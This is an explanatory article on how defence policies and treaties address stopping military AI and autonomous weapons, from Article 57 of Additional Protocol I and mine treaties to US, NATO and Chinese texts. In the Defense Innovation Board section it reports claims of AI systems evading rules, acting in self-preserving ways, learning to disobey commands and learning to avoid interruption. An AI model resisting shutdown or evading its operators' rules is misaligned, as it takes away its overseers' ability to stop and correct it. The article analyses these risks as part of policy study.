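# The ability to stop military AI in national defence policies and international texts

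## What it means to stop a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide weapons, to propose targets to commanders and to run vehicles and sensors with little supervision. The most autonomous of these systems are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A number of defence ministries, alliances and international bodies say that people must be able to stop such systems, especially when a system does something that neither its designers nor its users intended. They disagree on what stopping means. American and NATO policy requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system. Other texts cover ending an attack or taking a faulty system out of use, and some address stopping only indirectly or not at all.

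The difficulty of stopping a weapon in time is older than AI. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. The crew worked from many miles away, watching a screen of about five inches. An instant before impact, the person controlling the bomb saw movement on the bridge. It was a passenger train from Belgrade, and by then he "couldn't dump the bomb", as General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, put it the next day. The bomb cut a coach in half. The crew returned and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud had covered that end by the time the bomb got close, and it struck parts of the train that had slid forward. The two strikes killed at least ten people.

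Clark said the controller had less than a second. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the cockpit video, thought the controller had much longer. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, estimated that even on Wenz's figure the time was probably under 7 or 8 seconds. The committee recommended no investigation of either strike, though its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* places the failure earlier, arguing that an aircraft could have flown over the area first to check for trains, and waited.

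A human crew chose that target and guided that bomb, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but every rule on stopping has to deal with the problem its controller faced. He needed to see the train in time and still be able to divert the bomb in its last seconds. Another NATO pilot in the same campaign was able to do both. After launching a weapon at an enemy radar, he noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) retells the episode from a NATO press briefing. Quéguiner was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writing in his own name.

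### The vocabulary of stopping

Disengaging a system means breaking off what it is doing, such as an attack or a task, though the system may stay on. Deactivating it means making the system, or one of its functions, inoperative. The difference matters most when the system is moving or under fire. A drone that abandons its target and flies home has disengaged. If its operator deactivates the whole aircraft in mid-air, it falls on whatever is below. A ship's crew that deactivates a missile defence during an attack may be worse off than if they had left a malfunctioning system running.

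Terminating an engagement is narrower than either. An engagement is one use of force against a particular target, so ending it does not by itself prevent the weapon from starting another.

An attack that is suspended rather than cancelled may resume. On 14 April 1999, NATO first suspended and then cancelled attacks near Djakovica, where its aircraft had bombed convoys that the crews took for Serb military and police transport. The vehicles carried refugees, and some 70 to 75 people died. According to the ICTY committee's reconstruction, someone raised a doubt at about 12.40, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and an order to suspend attacks followed at around 13.00. Quéguiner writes that NATO sent a slower aircraft to look and cancelled the attacks after receiving reports that military and civilian vehicles were mixed together. The committee credited the crews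 with ceasing as soon as they knew of the civilians. By its timetable, however, the order came about twenty minutes after the doubt was raised, and one F-16 appears to have dropped three more bombs between 12.35 and 12.45.

Overriding a system means replacing its decision with a person's. An override does not necessarily stop the system, because an operator can also order a system that has held its fire to shoot. Withdrawal from service is an organisational decision, in which a commander or ministry takes a system, or every system of its type, out of use permanently or until it is fixed.

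Some of these acts need a person, while others can be automatic. Deactivation, for example, can be triggered by a command or a timer. A person can stop a weapon for a reason its designers did not foresee, provided that the information reaches them and their command reaches the weapon. An automatic mechanism needs neither a radio link nor a person watching, but it works only under conditions its builders chose, such as elapsed time, a flat battery or the loss of a signal. A timer would not have responded to the train at Grdelica. A policy that requires only that a system can be deactivated, without specifying who must be able to do it, therefore allows a weapon that no one can recall.

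How people can stop a system also depends on what kind of system it is. They can stop a launched munition only while it is still in flight, and their few options are to steer it away, disarm it or destroy it in the air. A loitering munition circles over an area before it strikes, so its operator has more time to stop it if the communications link holds.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions, for instance by proposing targets, but does not itself apply force. The ICRC treats it separately from autonomous weapons in its legal views on new technologies of warfare. Switching off the software does not itself stop an attack. Targets that it has proposed and officers have approved stay on the list until somebody checks them, so stopping the system properly also means dealing with its past output.

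An error by one drone can be a reason to stop a whole system or fleet. Copies of the same software share the same faults, so if one drone misreads a vehicle, the others probably will too. The person who notices may be a sergeant with authority over a single aircraft, while only a headquarters that has not yet heard about the error can ground all aircraft of that type.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

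International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, already contains a duty to stop. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, those carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, official edition, 1977). The same duty applies if the attack "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians", or damage to civilian objects, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

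The duties to verify targets and to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to suspend an attack has no such limit, and Quéguiner takes it to bind every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. He cites an example from the Australian military manual, in which an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre finds a protective emblem on the building. The crew must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation, and they may not bomb the building without it. A soldier who attacks anyway cannot use the order as a defence.

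Proportionality makes this harder. Suppose that commanders decide to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an advancing army. The gain depends on destroying all the bridges, so a tank driver who sees only one of them cannot weigh it. Some commentators have argued that criminal responsibility should then rest only on those who gave the orders. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that if the driver sees fleeing civilians take refuge under his bridge, he must at least suspend his fire until they have left or until his superiors, knowing of them, confirm the order. This seems the better reading, because the words "becomes apparent" would add little if only the planners' knowledge counted. It also shows how much the rule depends on someone being near the target, or watching it, to notice such a change. An autonomous weapon may have no such person once it is on its way.

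Article 57(2)(b) does not mention any technical feature, such as a data link, an abort command or a self-destruct charge, and an officer can comply with it by giving an order by radio. Whether it still implies an ability to deactivate is an open question. The Grdelica review does little to settle this because the committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation. It could clear a crew that had a few seconds at most to act without asking whether the bomb should have been easier to divert.

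The rule also covers only attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Ranking targets is not an act of violence, so the duty applies to a program that ranks them only indirectly, through the people who call off a strike it suggested. The first paragraph of Article 57 is broader. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Quéguiner argues that it has legal effect of its own. If so, a headquarters that kept using targeting software it knew to be faulty might break the law before any particular attack began, though this is an inference from his argument and he does not discuss such a case.

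The Protocol does not bind every state. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, in a personal capacity, pointed out that Israel and the United States are not parties. The speaker accepted that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires some precautions in attack, but noted disagreement about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rule. The ICRC holds that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities parallel the Protocol's and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

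### Mines and torpedoes that stop themselves

Weapons that act after their users have gone are an old problem in the law, and the older answer to it was mechanical. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), also known as Hague Convention VIII, entered into force in January 1910. Its first article, in the text that the US State Department publishes, forbids three things:

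- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

In each of these cases, the weapon must be built to become safe without a command when its user loses control of it or it misses its target. For anchored mines still in place, the states promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. States whose stocks did not meet the requirements agreed to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

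The convention applies only if every belligerent in the war is a party, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of its history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern influence mines. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has shaped the customary law on sea mines.

The term "self-deactivation" comes from a later treaty on land mines, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996). It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol distinguishes three automatic mechanisms. A self-destruction mechanism, built in or attached externally, "secures the destruction of the munition". A self-neutralization mechanism is built in and makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation makes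 a munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component" it needs to work, such as a battery. The protocol also defines remote control, as "control by commands from a distance", but only because some devices are set off that way. It does not require states to fit mines with a command that switches them off.

The strictest figures apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction fails as often as the protocol allows, the back-up must disable at least 99 per cent of the remaining mines. These are design standards, and the protocol includes no test that another state could use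 to check them.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay on the spot need not meet the figures if troops fence, mark and monitor the ground and clear the mines before they abandon it. Human supervision can therefore replace the mechanism. The duty is weaker for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". According to a report of the US Congress, the United States had entered the negotiations seeking self-destruct devices on all remotely delivered mines.

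Another clause in the protocol is also relevant to software. It bans any self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine itself has stopped working. The drafters had recognised that one function of a weapon can remain lethal after another has stopped.

The United Nations lists 106 parties to the amended protocol, which has been in force since 3 December 1998. A state that could not comply immediately could delay meeting the self-destruction and self-deactivation standards for older mines by up to nine years, until December 2007.

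### Kinds of text, and five questions to put to them

Most texts on stopping military AI are not binding, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that accept it, subject to any deferrals and conditions they have written into it.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems usually produces a consensus report. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sentence. The agreed text is not law, but a state that did not block it will find it awkward to disown. It also tends to be vague, because even the most reluctant party has to accept it. A draft by the group's Chair, such as the "rolling text" of 2024 to 2026, carries less weight because it commits no one. UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject are recommendations, and a majority can pass them despite objections.

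A political declaration is a public commitment by states that has no legal force. A government that abandons one suffers at most damage to its reputation. A ministry directive is an order within a single government. It binds officials and service personnel, and also binds companies if the ministry writes it into their contracts, but the ministry can amend it or grant exceptions, and other states cannot enforce it. An advisory opinion here is non-binding advice to a minister from an expert body such as France's Defence Ethics Committee. The term does not refer to the advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice.

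A text's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect. A directive can require an engineer to prove in a trial that the shutdown command works, which no clause of Additional Protocol I does. But a new minister can withdraw the directive, and the Protocol would still bind its parties.

Because the texts differ so much in kind and in wording, the same five questions have to go to each of them.

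1. What do people have to be able to stop? It may be one munition, one attack, a piece of software, or every system of a type.
2. Who or what does the stopping? The operator, a commander, a ministry and a built-in mechanism are all possible answers, and some texts give none.
3. What is the trigger? Under Article 57 it is new knowledge about the target or the harm. In the mine treaties it is lost control or the passage of time. In newer policies it is often unintended behaviour, which someone must first detect.
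4. How fast must the stop take effect? The Hague Convention allows an hour for a drifting mine and the 1996 protocol 30 days for most scattered ones, while Article 57 sets no figure.
5. What is the obligation? This depends on the kind of text and on its verbs, since "shall" and "to the extent feasible" are far apart even within one treaty. It depends also on whether the duty is to have the means of stopping or to use them. Article 57 obliges people to stop an attack and leaves the equipment to them; a policy can just as well demand the equipment and leave open when anyone must use it.

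## The American "governable" principle and its spread to NATO and the Political Declaration

The US Department of Defense's "governable" principle, one of its five ethical principles for AI, requires a means of stopping its AI systems but does not specify when anyone must use it. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, proposed the principle in *AI Principles* in October 2019. The department announced an edited version in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020. NATO's defence ministers agreed an AI strategy with a similar principle on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The United States then took the idea to other governments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it issued in February 2023 and revised that November.

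| Text | Duty | What stopping consists of | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" for it | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Department of Defense, February 2020 | The department "will design and engineer" it in | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |
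| NATO, October 2021 | AI applications "will allow for" it | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" | "unintended behaviour" |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | States "should design and engineer" it in | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | States "should implement appropriate safeguards", of which this is an example | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |

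"Human or automated" and "escalatory" appear only in the first text. Under the American principle and the February Declaration, the system must allow disengagement or deactivation, while NATO's strategy and the November Declaration give this as one example of a response.

### The "off switch question"

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, whose recommendations were not binding. Its members worked on the principles for 15 months. They considered the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comment, and tested the principles in a classified session with a "red team", a group that plays the adversary.

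The Defense Innovation Board voted on 31 October 2019, at a public meeting at Georgetown University in Washington. According to its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", mainly among seven members. Technical difficulties made the discussion harder, and several members, including the one who pressed the question, had dialled in. The board voted unanimously in favour.

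That member was Danny Hillis, a computer theorist and co-founder of the company Applied Invention. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* quotes him as saying that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". He said some of their behaviour was "actually kind of self-preserving", which he considered one of the most dangerous things about them. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, described the switch as separate hardware, such as a dedicated processor, that would prevent the software from doing anything engineers had decided it must never do.

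Medin's device is automatic and catches only what its builders listed in advance. A person is needed to catch the behaviour that worried Hillis, because designers find it hard to predict.

The wording changed on whether a human had to disengage the system. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) prints a version in which systems have the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems", without specifying who does so. The wording suggests that this was the draft from before the meeting. A VentureBeat report, reposted in Slashdot's *Defense Innovation Board Unveils AI Ethics Principles For the Pentagon*, describes the amendment that Hillis and the others agreed as a call "for human disengagement of deployed systems". C4ISRNET also described a last-minute change to emphasise that humans must have a way to deactivate a system. Yet the published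 text reads "human or automated". Press accounts differ on whether Hillis wanted a human switch or would have accepted either kind, since Federal News Network reported that he asked for one that works automatically or by hand.

Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) called the result a compromise. The concession was large, because under the wording "human or automated", a system with an automatic cut-off and no human control would comply. Guaranteeing that a person could make the final decision would have required "human and automated", or simply "human".

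### Why the Board did not ask for a complete shutdown

The Defense Innovation Board explained its reasoning in a long supporting document to its *AI Principles*. A footnote discusses whether the department should build AI systems that people can disable completely. The Board's arguments against this were that the armed forces already use non-AI systems that they "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". Its arguments in favour were two dangers. One was that AI systems meeting each other in a conflict might cause something like a "flash crash", a financial market collapse that automated traders set off among themselves in minutes. The other was that a system might learn to disobey commands, a concern the Board called "not unreasonable". The Board said it framed the principle as it did to balance these considerations.

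The comparison with existing weapons is fair only up to a point. Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and no one considers artillery ungovernable, but gunners know roughly where a shell will land when they fire it. Users know much less at launch about what a system will do if it goes on selecting targets for an hour, using software that may fail in ways its makers did not expect. The case for being able to stop such a system after launch is therefore stronger. The Board acknowledges the risk of unexpected failure in its own text, where it expects AI systems to fail and sometimes to "fail in surprising ways".

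According to the supporting document, the word "escalatory" came from the Board's wanting the department to consider the risks of unintended interactions with an adversary's systems, "such as escalatory dynamics". For example, two patrol drones from opposing sides might each react to the other's manoeuvres until one fires, even though neither has a fault that testing it alone would reveal.

The document is more specific about engineering than the principle is. In it, the Board recommended that designers provide, where appropriate, for "safe interruptibility", meaning that an operator can interrupt a system without spoiling what it learns. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. If an interruption reduces the reward, the software may learn to avoid being interrupted. The Board cited 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart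 Armstrong, which showed that some learning systems can come to behave optimally despite interruptions, and a later extension to groups of systems, but it still called the problem "no easy task".

The Board also advised that a system should detect when it is outside the conditions it was built for. It could then "reach back" to a human operator for guidance, or halt. The Board thought this important where the stakes were high and the technology immature, and less so in low-risk, mature uses. It accepted that humans could not supervise every system all the time, because of the number of interactions, the speed and the cost. It advised against using a system if operators foresee that deploying it to its full extent may lead to unintended harm. The one-sentence principle includes none of this engineering advice.

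### What the department changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. In the final text, the department "will" design and engineer its AI to fulfil its intended functions, where the Board had written "should". The final text also replaced the "unintended harm or disruption" that systems had to avoid with the broader "unintended consequences", although the Board's supporting document had already defined "harm" broadly enough to include damage to the department's own communications or its ability to conduct operations. The words "escalatory" and "human or automated" were removed.

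Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers adapting the language to suit the department. He said the "spirit and intent" of the Board's version had survived, and he pointed to the principle on traceability, where the department had gone further than the Board. His explanation, as reported in Navy Times, does not specifically address the deletion of "human or automated". The footnote on weapons that cannot be recalled suggests that the deletion was meant to avoid wording critics could quote against such weapons, but this is an inference.

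Dropping "escalatory" from the Board's phrase "unintended escalatory or other behavior" changed little, because the remaining words still cover unintended escalation. Neither version covers a system that escalates a conflict as its users intended.

The loss of "human or automated" also matters less than it might seem, since the Board's own text would have allowed an automatic cut-off alone. The deletion removed the sentence's only explicit mention of a person, though readers have tended to put one back. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, for example, describes the principle as requiring that "human operators" be able to disengage or deactivate. The phrase "human operators" does not appear in the adopted sentence, whose grammar even leaves it unclear whether the ability belongs to the AI or to the department. Shanahan's explanation, quoted in PBS's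 *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, which also doesn't specify who would use it.

The bigger limit is that the principle applies when a system behaves in unintended ways, whereas Article 57 applies when new information emerges about the target or the harm. At Grdelica, the bomb flew as its controller directed, but the train arrived before it hit. If an AI-guided weapon performed as designed in the same situation, the principle would not obviously require anyone to be able to stop it.

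The principle, however, covers much more than the law on attacks does. It applies to both combat and non-combat functions, so the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a program that schedules repairs as well as one that ranks targets.

### NATO turns stopping into an example

A year before NATO had an AI strategy, an article from NATO (2020) observed that some national principles imply specific design requirements. For example, it linked governability to the technical ability "to disengage or deactivate in case of unintended behaviour". The characteristics needed for this would then become part of design and testing.

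NATO's 2021 strategy is looser than the American principle. AI applications must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for "the ability to take steps" when a system shows unintended behaviour. The strategy lists disengagement and deactivation only as examples of such steps. An ally must therefore be able to respond when a system misbehaves, but it could argue that limiting the system to certain functions, or handing control back to a crew, is enough.

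This flexibility is practical because deactivating a system can be the riskier choice, as it may be for a ship under attack. The weaker wording also suits an alliance that agrees its texts by consensus and whose members buy different equipment. Either reason could explain the change, though NATO has stated neither. However, the phrase sets no minimum, so a step that slows a weapon's next engagement but leaves its current one running would still qualify.

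Air & Space Forces Magazine described the six NATO principles as similar to the American ones of 2020, "but with a plan to verify that the principles are followed". The alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board to put them into practice. The principles remain a commitment among allies, and each state still runs procurement and testing for its own forces.

NATO issued a revised AI strategy in July 2024, chiefly in response to generative AI. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the alliance had released only a summary with few details. The summary lists governability among the six principles that allies endorsed in 2021 and calls for AI adoption "in accordance with" them, but it does not define governability, so the 2021 definition still applies. It adds that allied testing facilities need to be able to determine, under a variety of technical and operational conditions, whether AI applications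 are safe to use in line with the principles. NATO (2024) also named implementing the principles as a priority. For governability, that would mean trials that record whether a person can stop the system, perhaps over a jammed link.

### From principle to tasks and tests

In the United States, Shanahan's centre was the first to be responsible for putting the principles into practice, and it promised procurement guidance, technical safeguards and training. In June 2022 the department issued a more detailed plan, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It assigns tasks to named offices under six headings, including governance, "warfighter trust", acquisition and the workforce.

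The plan addresses how to detect problems, which the governable principle assumes is possible. Under the heading of trust, it calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence in its output, and user feedback. It also calls for officials to prepare standard contract clauses that would let the government independently test a supplier's AI and monitor its performance, and that would provide a remedy if the department could not use the product in keeping with its own principles. Without such clauses, a unit that discovered a fault might be able to switch off its own copy but have no way to get the software repaired.

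The plan lists these tasks for an administration, but the list is not evidence that anyone completed them. The plan also does not specify how fast a system must stop. A programme office has to work that out for each system, because a one-second delay is very long for a missile defence but negligible for a logistics program.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds for weapons

The department has a more exact text for weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it is often summarised, as in the Associated Press report on PBS, as a rule that humans must control autonomous weapons. The 2012 edition's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Defense Innovation Board quotes, covers such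 weapons whether or not operators can override them.

The rule on stopping in DoD Directive 3000.09 has a different trigger from the governable principle. Testing must establish that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and geographic area that its commander and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or seek more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 edition already had the time limit, and the 2023 edition added the geographic limit.

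Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to search for radars for thirty minutes in an area ten kilometres wide. It finds one in the twenty-ninth minute but cannot reach it before the time is up. Because nothing has malfunctioned, the governable principle would have no clear application. Under the directive, the munition must break off or ask the operator. If an enemy is jamming the radio link, it can only break off. The rule therefore provides an automatic stop when no person can intervene, much as the Hague Convention did for drifting mines. This stop depends entirely on the limits the commander chose. A large area and a long time limit leave plenty of room for an attack that looks lawful but is aimed at the wrong vehicle.

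The directive also requires that operators get understandable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The word "functions" is helpful because it allows a crew to turn off automatic firing and keep the radar on. The definition of operator-supervised weapons is stricter, requiring that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, must not start choosing new targets if they lose contact with the operator.

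None of this guarantees that a person can recall every American weapon. The directive allows autonomous weapons that run without live supervision, though many require a special review by senior officials. The deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

It also leaves out classes of equipment such as mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. In 2019, Medin said the department would face its hardest questions in cyber operations, because operators cannot limit the scope of an action there as they can in the physical world. The one-sentence principle of 2020 is therefore the main American text on stopping cyber tools and decision-support software.

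### The two versions of the Political Declaration

The United States presented the Declaration in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague. That version's provision on stopping systems repeats the department's principle almost word for word, with "States" in place of "The Department" and "should" in place of "will". Under it, states should design and engineer military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems, and add other safeguards against serious failures.

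American diplomats then consulted other governments, and the November version reverses the order, putting safeguards first. Under this version, states should implement safeguards, such as ways of detecting and avoiding unintended consequences and of responding when a system misbehaves. Disengaging or deactivating the system is only an example of a response. A state could therefore endorse the Declaration, adopt other safeguards that it considered appropriate, and field a system that no one can deactivate, without contradicting the text. That would have been harder to reconcile with the February version.

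The most likely explanation is that the broader wording was easier for more governments to accept, especially those that already had NATO's "such as" in their own policies. This is an inference from the texts and their timing. It fits another change between the two versions, the removal of a passage on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new wording also has a reasonable technical justification, the same one as at NATO, which is that deactivation is the wrong response in some situations. But a drafter who wanted only to allow for those situations could have written that systems must permit disengagement or deactivation unless it would increase the danger, and the November text contains no such requirement.

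Under both versions, states should monitor AI that learns or updates itself in service, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. This is relevant to Hillis's worry about systems that learn. An off switch is presumably such a feature, so passing a shutdown test before deployment would not be enough for a system whose software changes every week.

In late November 2024, the State Department listed 58 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China or Russia. Endorsing states commit to carry out the measures and support them publicly, but the Declaration has no inspections or complaints procedure and doesn't require states to show that any particular system complies.

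### The American texts after the 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. It puts speed first and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its users want). It also directs officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot restrict what the department does with their products.

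The strategy changes the context in which officials apply the older texts, but it does not cancel a directive. The department does that by reissuing or withdrawing the directive. Some evidence suggests that Directive 3000.09 survived. The terms that OpenAI published from its agreement with the department at the end of February 2026 cite the directive, by its January 2023 date, as a source of testing requirements for AI in autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that the directive was in force in February and weaker evidence that it remained so in the autumn. "Any lawful use" does not conflict with the directive on its face either, because the clause limits what suppliers can forbid, while the directive is a restraint the department places on itself.

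The status of the five principles is less certain. The 2020 announcement now sits on the department's website under a banner that describes it as part of "a historical collection" and warns that some of the information may be outdated. The banner does not show that anyone has revoked the principles. The 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, so "governable" still has force for those weapons while the directive stands. It has no comparable support outside weapons, and the new strategy's preference for speed could have the most effect on targeting software and other decision aids.

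The Declaration is a political commitment that does not expire when a president leaves office, but nothing obliges the next president to act on it. The count of 58 endorsements dates from the last weeks of the Biden administration, so it does not measure support in late 2026. In February 2026, the United States declined to join the joint text at the REAIM summit in A Coruña. This suggests less enthusiasm in Washington for such commitments, although it was not a withdrawal from the Declaration, which the United States had written.

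## China's "impossibility of termination" criterion

The American principle makes the ability to stop a system a design goal for all military AI. China's proposals to the CCW talks instead use the inability to stop a weapon to help define which autonomous weapons states should ban. China's English texts list this "impossibility for termination" as one of five characteristics in the definition. It first appeared in a position paper of April 2018 and returned, with a different role, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Both papers are proposals and bind no one, including the Chinese armed forces.

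### From a definition to a prohibited class

China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) before it had proposed a definition of them. Its December 2016 paper, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, called for a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their manufacture.

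The 2018 paper introduced the five characteristics as a description of LAWS in general. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, quotes them in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and notes that the paper no longer supported a protocol. On 13 April, a few days after the paper, the Chinese delegation nonetheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Asked by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), it said that it did not support banning their development or production. Kania reports that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement.

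In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The five characteristics now describe only the unacceptable class:

1. Lethality, meaning that the weapon has a sufficient charge and the means to kill.
2. Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
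3. "Impossibility for termination", meaning that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing, meaning that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

For LAWS as a whole, China suggested a wider description, "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". Under the 2018 description, a weapon with an off switch was not a LAWS, so an agreement on LAWS would not have covered it. Under the 2022 scheme, such a weapon can be a LAWS, and states should regulate it.

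The termination clause also changed slightly, from no way to terminate "the device" in the 2018 version that Kania quotes to no way to terminate "the operation" in the 2022 version. Ending an operation is closer to disengaging a weapon than to deactivating it. The 2018 wording arguably covers a drone that its operator can call off a target but cannot switch off in flight, while the 2022 wording does not. However, the difference may come only from translation. China (2022) first circulated the later paper in July as an "unofficial translation", and the official version of 9 August has the same clause.

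### Suspension "at any time"

Under the 2022 paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to use them in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner", and the weapons must comply with the principles of IHL. The paper also requires that they "can be suspended by human beings at any time".

China had used similar words a few months earlier. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military AI in general and does not list five characteristics. It states that relevant weapon systems must be under human control and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". A state could meet that standard by making an effort, even if the effort failed. The 2022 paper is stricter because it treats a weapon as acceptable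 only if people can suspend it at any time.

China's wording goes further in one respect than the American principle, which concerns unintended behaviour. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon for any reason, such as a train arriving on a targeted bridge. It also specifies that humans do the suspending. But it covers only weapons. A program that recommends targets falls outside the 2022 description of LAWS because it carries no lethal payload, and the 2021 suspension clause is also limited to weapon systems.

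The paper uses "terminate" for unacceptable weapons and "suspend" for acceptable ones, but defines neither verb. If both verbs are read literally, a weapon that an operator could pause for five minutes but never stop permanently would meet the suspension requirement and still have the third characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. This overlap is probably unintended.

### A loitering munition with an abort command

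Whether a stop command is enough to keep a weapon out of the ban depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. The 2022 paper is not entirely clear about this. It introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to", which allows for more characteristics and does not settle how many a weapon needs. However, the next paragraph proposes a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". This is the only legal instrument the paper proposes, although an earlier paragraph asks states in general terms to prohibit the unacceptable weapons. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, also calls the traits cumulative in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

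Suppose an operator sends a munition to loiter over an area and attack any tanks it finds. An American statement to the CCW talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), classifies a similar missile as autonomous when it finds its own tanks, but not when the operator picks out a particular one. The loitering munition is lethal because it has a warhead, and if no one guides it after launch, it arguably has the second characteristic as well. But it attacks only tanks, and its software does not learn in flight, so the ban would not cover it even if it had no abort command.

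A munition that attacks anything that moves, keeps retraining itself in unpredictable ways and has no abort command would have all five characteristics of the weapons China would ban. Adding a working abort command would take it out of that class because its operation could then be terminated, even though it would kill exactly as before if no one used the command. The munition may also lose the second characteristic, the absence of human control during the task, because an operator who can call it off keeps some control.

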